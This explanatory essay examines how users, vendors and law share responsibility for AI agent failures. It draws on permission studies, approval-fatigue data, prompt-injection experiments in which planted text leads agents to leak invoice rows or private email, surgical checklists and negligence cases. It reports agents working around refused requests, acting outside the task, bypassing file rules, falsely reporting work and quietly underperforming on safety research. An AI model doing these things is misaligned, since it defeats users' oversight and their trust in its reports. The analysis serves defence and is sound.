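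The participants mostly didn't decide in advance, so the experiment is weak evidence against doing so. It is better evidence that offering people rules won't make them decide. The participants also had a harder job than the lettings manager, because they were setting general rules without knowing which actions would come up. The manager is setting limits for one task, and she knows it doesn't require the agent to send or delete anything.

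The researcher also decided which requests counted as "overreach", and a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance she hadn't asked for. All 31 rule-setters who saw a request to call the airport about their flight approved it, which doesn't look like a mistake. The approvals that contradicted people's earlier answers are more worrying. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule-setter who had answered "never" later received a request for that kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

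The day was simulated, with no real money or messages. The groups differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which feature of the rules made the difference. Yan also assigned people at random only at first, and later recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people analysed from before that change, the gaps were slightly larger (25.0 and 19.0 points), but only 16 of them had set rules. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their feeling of control did not indicate how much overreach they had let through.

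### How practitioners decide what to allow

For their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Their decisions about permissions depended mainly on how much damage an action could do and whether it fitted the task. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. About two-thirds were less willing to let an agent delete files or do something that didn't match what they had asked for.

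These rules of thumb are sensible, but read-only access still lets an agent read a password or a planted instruction. The practitioners seemed to recognise part of this danger, since 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. By that standard, most of them would refuse the lettings manager's task.

People who know which requests deserve care don't always read them. Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and about a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, asked to deliver something within three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything". These volunteers were describing their own habits, and they probably overstated how carefully they read.

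Refusing an agent's request may not stop it from doing what was refused, either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. He could have prevented this by giving it access to only that project, but the first interviewee could hardly have listed every possible workaround in advance.

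### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous.

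Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Sending fewer requests may not help much if people aren't reading the first ones. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home.

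Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%, and the company said it was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. Both results can be true, because careful human review is much better than what most people do.

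Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different design, and people often trust flawed plans, but users are at least reading the plans. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and concerns something the user has an opinion about.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approvals, but they also interrupt it more often, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

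People also loosen the limits in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some typed commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. A user tired of approving small Python scripts may allow every command that starts with "python", which permits almost anything. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

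About half of the practitioners in the October survey said they set constraints before an agent starts, and about half of Claude Code's command-line users had used their settings to remove some constraints. The same people may well do both. For example, someone could forbid the agent to touch one folder and, a week later, allow every Python command because the permission requests are annoying.

### An older check before the start

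The best-known older evidence comes from phones. In 2012, Android showed users an app's permissions before installation, and they could cancel if they disliked the list. This check came at handover and only once per app, so repeated requests can't explain how users responded.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% looked at the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. According to 2012 slides by Egelman, one of the researchers, 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the permissions existed.

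This result is discouraging if the aim of moving a decision to the start is to make people think about it. But the screen required a decision about the whole app when the person had already chosen it and wanted to use it, and cancelling meant going without it. The lettings manager can disconnect the accounts software and still get her letters, so she loses much less by refusing one permission. She also has a reason to look at the list, because she is choosing the connections herself. The study doesn't show whether that would be enough to make her look.

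### When every step looks harmless

Approval can fail even when the user reads every request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user said must stay private.

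In one study, researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe, and gave each volunteer one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
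| Also the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked in a summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to have helped a lot. It is less certain that the linked summary helped more than the plain log. After adjustment, people did 7.9 points better with the summary, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether they saw the summary or the log.

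Volunteers who expect half the requests to be unsafe probably check more carefully than someone who sees an unsafe one twice a year. These volunteers still approved more than half of the unsafe actions on the simplest screen, which resembles an ordinary approval request. They took at least twice as long to read the better screens. Half a minute is reasonable for one letter to an auditor, but few people would spend that long on each of a hundred actions.

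The approval screen can show the original limits only if the user stated them at the start. Reviewers in the study saw the log and the limits on the same screen, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But a reviewer who can reread "summary totals only" has a definite limit to compare the file with, and including it in the brief takes the user only three words.

Restricting the agent's access wouldn't have prevented this case, because an agent can't reconcile invoices without reading them. Instead, the user could have the agent produce the totals, then open the file and send it herself.

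Hossain and colleagues also tried blocking actions automatically. Their monitor recorded which files the agent had used to make each new file and compared each action with the user's limits. With one of the two agents, the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0% without anybody reading a request. That agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs with the monitor and 104 without it. When the monitor could see only some of the agent's activity, it blocked much more legitimate work. Both agents ran on small models, and scripts simulated the tasks.

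### Do people notice a compromised agent?

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users notice when planted text has taken over an agent. The study had 303 participants, most of whom used AI every day or frequently. Each completed three tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly manipulated. One agent ranked job candidates according to a hidden note in a CV, and another followed a malicious email, sent out private information and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

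Among people shown a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem, including those who answered "unsure", and 2.7% could say what was wrong. Only 24% had noticed the warning. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed a problem to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the differences between the warnings' results are less certain than they look.

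The interrupting alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, so something had to recognise the output as suspicious first. Even with the alert, three-quarters of people noticed nothing. The alert helped most where people could easily check the result. It raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task.

Before the tasks, about three-quarters of the participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the others. Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts were more vulnerable, because 6.8% of them noticed a problem under the general warning, compared with 9.6% of other users. That gap is too small to support the claim, but it is still worrying that expertise gave no visible protection.

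People who judged that the agent's output didn't match their expectations were more likely to report a problem (24.3% compared with 6.9%). The causation may go the other way, since noticing a problem would make anyone rate the output as inconsistent. Still, a user can notice a mismatch only if she expected something specific. A manager who knows that 30 tenants owe money will question a list of 26, whatever caused the error.

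### Do short checklists work in surgery?

Surgeons have tested short checks before risky work on a much larger scale. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that had adopted a 19-item checklist to improve communication in the operating team and make care more consistent. Deaths and complications fell significantly, and the UK and Canada later made such checklists compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

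In 2014, Urbach and colleagues published a far larger study of surgical checklists across Ontario. It covered 109,341 patients before hospitals introduced the checklists and 106,360 afterwards, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies. They found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* puts the fall in deaths at 8.5% in Ontario, compared with 47% in the earlier study. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced checklists, so other improvements in the hospitals could have affected either result.

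One explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and found that teams went through the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it wasn't. Urbach co-authored the paper, so he had some interest in explaining his own result, though this explanation reflects poorly on the hospitals.

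Another explanation is that good hospitals have less to gain. At a large Chilean hospital, the odds of dying fell by almost 30% with a surgical checklist. The study, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, suggests that checklists help most where standards of care still have room to improve. If that is right, a checklist for agents would help beginners more than experienced users who already make the same checks out of habit.

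Haynes himself later worked on a third explanation. In *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* (2017), he, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues acknowledged uneven results across whole populations and argued that a checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave. Their twelve-part programme in South Carolina therefore gave people the list and trained them to use it as a team.

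These explanations are compatible, and the first seems the best supported. A checklist can't prevent much if people tick it without doing what it says. The lettings manager also works alone, so nobody can speak up when she skips an item, as a nurse can with a surgeon. She would do better with checks that produce something she can see. Instead of ticking "backup tested", for example, she could open a restored copy of the ledger, which she can't do without restoring it.

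### Which checks have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for limits that software enforces. The "never" rules on private information stopped every action they covered without hurting task performance, and Hossain's monitor prevented most unsafe actions without human help. A real product's settings may not work as well, because a scripted simulation enforces its rules perfectly. But enforced limits don't depend on people's attention, which was limited in every study that examined it.

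The evidence is weaker for asking the user about a few actions and showing her enough to judge them. The experiments with better screens and interrupting alerts support this approach, but they were small or had reporting problems. A general warning at the start did very little. A long series of requests to approve single actions also works badly, whether or not people read them, as the planted commands and the forbidden workflows show. Wang and colleagues describe users as caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. Enforced limits are the most promising way to avoid both, because the user doesn't need to be asked about actions the agent can't take.

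Support for trial runs, backups and a clear brief comes instead from tests of agents and incident reports. The tests show that agents break limits nobody has stated, and the reports show that people with a recent copy of their files recover more easily. It is reasonable to act on this evidence, but it doesn't show that people told to make these checks would make them properly, and the phone and surgery studies give some reason to doubt that they would.

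Nobody seems to have run a trial that directly tests whether the checks help. Researchers would randomly assign people either to make a set of checks before giving agents their own real tasks or to start as they normally do, then count the losses in each group. The trial would have to be large because serious harm is rare. If one task in 200 went badly wrong without the checks, and the checks halved that rate, researchers would need about 9,400 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many tasks came from the same people.

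That is far beyond a study with 113 volunteers, but a company that sells agents could manage it. Anthropic's survey of its office product covered 1.2 million sessions. The trial should also record how long the checks take and how often people give up on the task, because a ten-minute check isn't worth making before every letter if it prevents one small mistake a year.

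## Which failures should count as obvious at handover?

If a check costs more than the harm it prevents, nobody can fairly blame a user for skipping it. Blame makes sense only for failures she could have seen coming and cheaply prevented. No court or professional body seems to have defined those failures for AI agents. The following test has no legal force and is assembled here from negligence law, sales law and research on how people judge accidents afterwards. A failure should count as obvious at handover if it meets four conditions:

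- A sign of it was available before the agent started.
- A person in the user's role could have found and understood the sign with modest effort.
- People in that role generally knew that such a sign can lead to harm.
- A cheap remedy existed.

The note with the bank login in the lettings office's shared folder meets all four criteria. A search for "login" would find it, anyone can tell what it opens, most office workers know that written-down passwords are risky, and changing the password takes minutes. By contrast, if the agent ignores a clear instruction one afternoon, there was no sign in the settings or the brief that morning that it would.

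Requiring an easy remedy has more to do with blame than with visibility. A user can see a danger clearly and still have no sensible response except not to use the agent.

### What a check has to be worth

Under US negligence law, people must take reasonable care. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, part of an open legal casebook, quotes the main factors from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: how likely harm foreseeably is, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome the precautions are. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had already put these factors into a formula. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a person who skips the precaution is negligent when

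B < P × L.

Suppose a user could spend $5 worth of her time finding out what an access token can delete. If she doesn't, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing data worth $50,000. Her expected loss is $50, ten times the cost of checking, so by Hand's formula she should check.

This assumes that the check always catches the problem. If it would catch the problem only one time in ten, it saves an expected $5 and breaks even, and if she ticks the box without looking, it saves nothing.

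Nobody knows the real probability, because incident reports don't show how many people did the same thing safely. But a fully effective $5 check against a $50,000 loss is worth making whenever the risk is above 1 in 10,000, so the user only has to judge whether the risk is higher than that. If the check stays valid for 50 similar tasks, it costs 10 cents per task and is worth making whenever the risk per task is above 1 in 500,000. This is a good reason to spend more effort on lasting permissions than on the wording of any one request.

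The facts of Hand's case are at least as useful as the formula. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines of some barges in New York Harbor, and six of the barges soon broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and had made up an excuse.

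Hand didn't blame the attendant's absence for the breakaway, since the men from the tug would have ignored any protest from him. But an attendant on board would have noticed the leak, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. Hand therefore let the owner recover the full cost of the collision but only two-thirds of the cost of the sinking.

The same division makes sense for agents. If an agent deletes data and the company has no recent, separate backup, the company has caused part of the loss but not the deletion itself. On this reasoning, PocketOS's weak backups would count against it only for the missing bookings.

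Hand also limited what an owner must do. The attendant has to go ashore sometimes, and in Hand's words "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Likewise, reasonable care can't mean watching an agent every minute. Hand expected someone on board during working hours because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic. Similarly, an agent that works on a live customer database deserves more care than one that works on a copy, because its mistakes are more likely to do harm.

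### Obvious to whom?

Sales law has long separated the defects a buyer should notice from those he can't. Under *Section 2-316* of the Massachusetts sales code, a buyer who has examined the goods, or refused to, gets no implied warranty against defects that an examination ought to have revealed. Most U.S. states use a version of the same code.

According to the official comments on the code, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a buyer has no excuse for missing an obvious defect. Under these comments, a professional buyer takes the risk of every defect that a professional in the field ought to notice, while an ordinary buyer takes the risk only of those a layman might be expected to notice. After a simple examination, neither takes the risk of a defect that was hidden or that only a chemical test would have revealed.

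The code covers goods, so a court might not apply it to an agent that people rent as an online service. But its distinctions fit well. A programmer who creates a token is like the professional buyer, and the lettings manager is like the layman.

Negligence law seems stricter at first. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts textbook, describes the standard as objective, meaning that it depends on what a reasonable person would have known and done, not on what the defendant actually thought. So the manager couldn't excuse herself by saying that she never thought of the shared folder.

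Judges have disagreed about how much a reasonable person can be expected to know. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, a 1999 ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes an 1898 Boston case in which a pedestrian named Lorenzo fell into a coal delivery hole. Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, thought a heap of coal beside the hole was warning enough. Justice Knowlton dissented, pointing out that it was dark, the street was crowded, and Lorenzo had just arrived from Spain and had never seen coal delivered that way. According to the Second Circuit, later courts have mostly sided with Knowlton.

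An access token with no way to limit it should alarm someone who creates tokens every week, but someone who has never made one will see only a string of letters. This is why the test for an obvious failure refers to a person in the user's role.

The standard for what counts as obvious shouldn't go so far as to excuse people for whatever they happen not to know, because ignorance would then be the best defence. A business owner who connects an agent to a live database has taken on a specialist's job, so he should either meet a specialist's standard or find someone who does. Similarly, a nursing assistant must turn down a procedure she isn't competent to perform.

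### Why failures look obvious afterwards

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, a set of experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. In one, participants read about a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. People who didn't know how it ended gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance. Those who were told that the British won gave it more than one in two. People who were told of a different outcome rated that one as more likely instead.

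Telling people to disregard the outcome doesn't solve the problem. When Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they didn't know the result, they still gave inflated estimates.

Almost everything written about agent failures is written after the event, so readers also judge them with hindsight. Anyone who reads about PocketOS knows what the agent did with the token it found. The day before, the file that held the token looked like files at many other companies. People don't write articles about tokens that sit in a folder for years without causing harm.

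The test partly protects against hindsight because some of it concerns facts that an investigator can date, such as whether the settings page showed the permission on the morning of the handover. But "modest effort" and "generally knew" still leave plenty of room for hindsight. The investigator can partly correct for this by describing the setup, but not the outcome, to several people in the same role and asking what they would change before starting. If hardly any of them mention the token, it probably wasn't obvious to people in that role. The investigator should include a few setups that caused no trouble, since people who suspect a disaster will look harder than they would at work.

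### What users recall and notice

The MANDATE study by Mittal and colleagues gives some evidence on which failures users recognise without investigating. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drafted a list of failure types from 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed, which added six for a total of 23. A classifier found at least one failure in 4,367 of the posts (fewer than 3%). When it reported a failure, it was usually right (average precision was 95%), but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

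| Common failure types | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected course | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% |
| Costing far more than the task warranted | 9.1% |
| Acting on work outside the task | 7.5% |

Mittal and colleagues then recruited 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each user first described a failure from their own experience, then read short scenarios for five of the 23 types. They said whether they had experienced each failure and rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

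Only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure, and the unaided answers covered just 14 of the 23 types. After people read the scenarios, every type turned out to have happened to at least one of them. Mittal and colleagues conclude that users struggle to recall the range of failures they have met. But they asked each person for only one story, which makes the 14 less striking. Even if all 23 types came to mind equally often, 36 stories with one type each would cover only about 18.

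Other results support their conclusion better. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, yet nobody in the study had mentioned it unprompted. More generally, the types of failure people recalled most often weren't the ones most of them had experienced. So a user who asks herself what could go wrong will probably overlook failures she has already experienced, and a written list would help. It would be harsh to call a failure obvious just because she would recognise it from a description.

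Across the 23 types, failures that seemed more serious also tended to seem harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites and 0 means no relationship. Bypassing a security control was rated most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing private information at 4.14. But only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and even if their averages were exact, a correlation based on 23 types has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to −0.8. So we can be fairly confident that the correlation is negative, but not about how strong it is.

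These ratings also concern noticing a failure when it happens, so they don't show that serious failures are invisible beforehand. Some may be easier to notice at handover. A user is unlikely to see an agent bypass a security control during a short run, but the password it uses may have been in the folder for years, where the user could have found it before handing over the task.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Experience may teach users what to look for. However, people can only report failures they noticed, so those who reported experience were bound to include people who had found the failure noticeable.

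The most common remedy people suggested was changing the instructions, at 36%. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards better instructions and more checking by hand. This is a little discouraging because enforced limits are better supported by evidence, so some users seem to favour what is convenient after experiencing a failure.

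### Sorting the failures

The sorting below is based on what should be obvious in December 2026 to an office user without technical training. A failure that only a specialist would recognise may still be obvious to whoever set the agent up.

| Group | Failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | The agent sends, deletes or pays when the task didn't require it | The settings list the permission, and the user can usually switch it off |
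| Obvious | A deletion is permanent because the backup doesn't work | Restoring one file would have revealed the fault |
| Obvious | The agent runs for hours or spends too much | The user knows whether she set a limit |
| Obvious | The agent works from last month's list | The file has a date, and a new export takes a minute |
| Specialist | A token allows far more than its name suggests | Only people who work with tokens know to distrust the name |
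| Specialist | The agent gets around a file rule by typing a command | The rule looks complete to anyone who doesn't know how the harness applies it |
| Specialist | Text planted in an email redirects the agent | Anyone can see that strangers write to the mailbox, but few office workers know that an agent may obey them |
| Specialist | Compaction drops a rule typed in the chat | The user can see where the rule is, but has probably never heard of compaction |
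| Not visible | The agent ignores a clear instruction still in its context | Nothing distinguishes this run from the runs in which it obeys |
| Not visible | The agent reports work it hasn't done | The report doesn't exist yet |
| Not visible | A setting does less than its label promises | The only sign available to the user is wrong |

Planted text is the hardest failure to classify. News stories about it are common enough that some readers would already call it obvious, but most of the stories are about coding tools and browsers, so the lettings manager has little reason to connect them with a tenant's email. Someone who sells or installs office agents should make that connection.

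A test email can sometimes show that a label overstates what the product does, but it may miss the problem if the product only sometimes skips approval, as Claude did.

False reports count as invisible at handover, even though many people know that agents make them, because knowing this doesn't tell the user whether this agent will make one today. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. Inspecting settings or instructions beforehand would not have revealed this.

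General knowledge still gives the user a reason to limit the damage, as the leak did for the barge's owner. The manager can't foresee a false report, but she can plan to catch one by checking the letters against the totals in the accounts software. If she skips that check and four tenants never get a letter, she is at fault for some of the delay in discovering the false report, though not for the report itself.

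One incident can include failures from every group. At PocketOS, no one could have foreseen the model's guess, checking what the token could access was a job for a specialist, and anyone responsible for a company's data should have asked where the backups were. The faulty backup in the TV4 case belongs in the first group.

### The case against the user

The user chose to grant the access, and she can tell whether a shared folder holds one letter template or the office's bank login, while the vendor can't. She also knows which permissions the task needs and how badly a mistake would hurt the business. She benefits from the work, and if vendors paid for every loss, she would have less reason to check what she was sharing.

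Some users also remove protection on purpose. The Cursor user who turned off delete protection did, and he would have learned nothing new from better wording on the screen.

This argument is strongest when the same person installs the agent, chooses its connections and types the request, and much weaker when an employee inherits the setup. In *Liriano*, a meat grinder injured the hand of a 17-year-old who had been in his job for a week. The manufacturer had supplied the grinder with a safety guard, but it came off while his employer owned the machine, before he ever used it. A jury put 95% of the liability on the employer and 5% on the manufacturer, and a partial retrial assigned a third of the fault to the young man.

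The owner of the lettings office is in a similar position to that employer. He connected the whole mailbox and the accounts software before the manager typed anything. She would still be at fault for not checking a settings page she could open, but less at fault than he is.

### The case against the vendor

Pochampally and colleagues argue that users of current agents can't inspect planned actions beforehand, set a permission for each kind of action, or review a structured log afterwards. This is too sweeping, since several products now offer some of these controls. But it was true of enough products in 2026 to matter, because a user isn't careless for failing to use a control she doesn't have.

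Where a control exists, the vendor may have hidden it. Under the sales code, a seller can't shift the risk of visible defects to a buyer just by making the goods available for inspection. The seller has to demand that the buyer examine them fully, which puts the buyer on notice. If a buyer clearly relies on the seller's description instead of their own examination, the description becomes a warranty. By analogy, a permissions page several menus deep shouldn't shift much responsibility to the user. A label such as "Needs approval" should count against the vendor if the product sometimes skips the approval.

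A warning can be useful even when the danger is obvious, because it can also tell people that a safer option exists. The Second Circuit made this point in *Liriano*, where the manufacturer argued that the danger of a meat grinder was obvious. The court compared a sign that warns of a steep road with one that also points to a detour. Drivers can see the hill for themselves, but they may not know about the other road. Vendors might similarly argue that everyone knows agents can delete files, but an agent's set-up screen could still offer to connect one folder instead of the whole drive when the user makes the connection.

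Some dangers call for more than a warning. Under a New Mexico jury instruction on product design, published by NMOneSource, even an obvious risk is unacceptable if a reasonably prudent supplier would expect users to fail to protect themselves from it. Vendors of agents have good reason to expect this, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

For some failures, fixing the product is also cheaper than having every user check. Suppose a million people use an agent, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $50,000 through a confusing default. The expected loss per user is 50 cents, so a check that costs $5 isn't worth making. If everyone made it, they would spend $5 million to prevent about ten losses totalling $500,000. But if the vendor can change the default for $200,000, the change is worth making. So a user can be right to skip a check while the vendor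 is negligent for leaving the default in place.

Vendors can fairly reply that strict defaults can annoy people into switching protection off. That is a reason to choose the defaults carefully, perhaps by blocking only the few actions that nobody can undo, but it doesn't excuse a misleading screen.

It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it could see and change. The user is responsible for signs she could read in her role, and whoever connected the accounts is responsible for signs that person should have understood. The vendor is responsible for what its product hid or misdescribed, and for common failures it could have fixed once for everybody. These responsibilities can overlap, as they did with the meat grinder. There will still be losses that no one could have prevented at a reasonable cost, and the user should settle in the contract, before the first task, who bears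 them.

### What the law has decided so far

In California, people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to state law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, with effect from 1 January 2026.

The section covers users as well as vendors, but it doesn't make either automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else. If a California tenant sued over a threatening letter, the lettings office couldn't simply blame the agent. It could argue that nobody in a similar office would have foreseen the letter, or that the vendor's screen had misled the staff. A court would then have to consider much the same questions as in the test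 for obviousness.

A federal appeals court has also considered who acts when an agent does something online. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's store, and sued when the Assistant went in. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, so Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in the user's address at checkout.

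In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (August 2026), Judge Smith concluded for the Ninth Circuit that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. He worried that Amazon's reading of the federal anti-hacking law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in.

Users shouldn't read too much into this ruling either way. The court was deciding whether to keep a temporary order against Perplexity, and it ruled only on what "access" means in two computer-crime laws. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including negligence. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the result depended on the product's design, because the user's own browser contacted Amazon. The result might be different for an agent that contacts a shop directly from the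 vendor's servers. The ruling also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service, so a careful user should check whether a site allows agents before sending one there.

Vendors can face legal claims too. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. A federal court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent and could therefore be liable itself. The court did not find that Workday had done anything wrong.

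### How publicity makes a hidden risk obvious

A failure can become obvious without any change in the technology, because the test depends partly on what people generally know. The business news site PYMNTS reports a warning from Frankfurt Kurnit that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards become firmer.

Before July 2025, a business owner could reasonably have thought that telling an agent to change nothing would protect a live database. After the coverage of Replit's deletion, that was much harder to believe. The PocketOS deletion similarly made the risk of stray access tokens harder to overlook. *Nine Seconds*, an article by the law firm Wilk Auslander about preparing for AI lawsuits, uses that deletion to show how such a case begins. A company whose lawyers circulate articles like this will find it hard to claim it didn't know the risk if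 the same thing happens there.

A fair judgement applies the standard from the date of the handover. Someone who left a broad token in a project folder in March 2026 shouldn't be held to December's standard, even if the lawsuit comes later. The standard also changes faster in some jobs than in others. Invented citations are now an obvious failure to lawyers, who have seen judges punish colleagues for them and have guidance from their state bars, but the lettings manager has no professional body to warn her about compaction.

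Famous failures are also an unreliable guide to what can go wrong, and a user who prepares only for them may be guarding against last year's problems. The story that an AI agent deleted TV4's season was probably wrong, although anyone who tested a backup after reading it still did something useful. The warning about Railway's instant deletions went out of date when Railway added a delay. In the MANDATE study, the share of failures in which an agent didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months, while the share in which agents ran too long or cost too much grew.

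Vendors usually find out about failures sooner than users. Programmers had filed dozens of public reports about file rules that typed commands could get around, and harness vendors could read them long before an office worker heard of the problem. When a risk is obvious to the vendor but not yet to its customers, the vendor should fix it or tell customers plainly on the screen where they set the rule.
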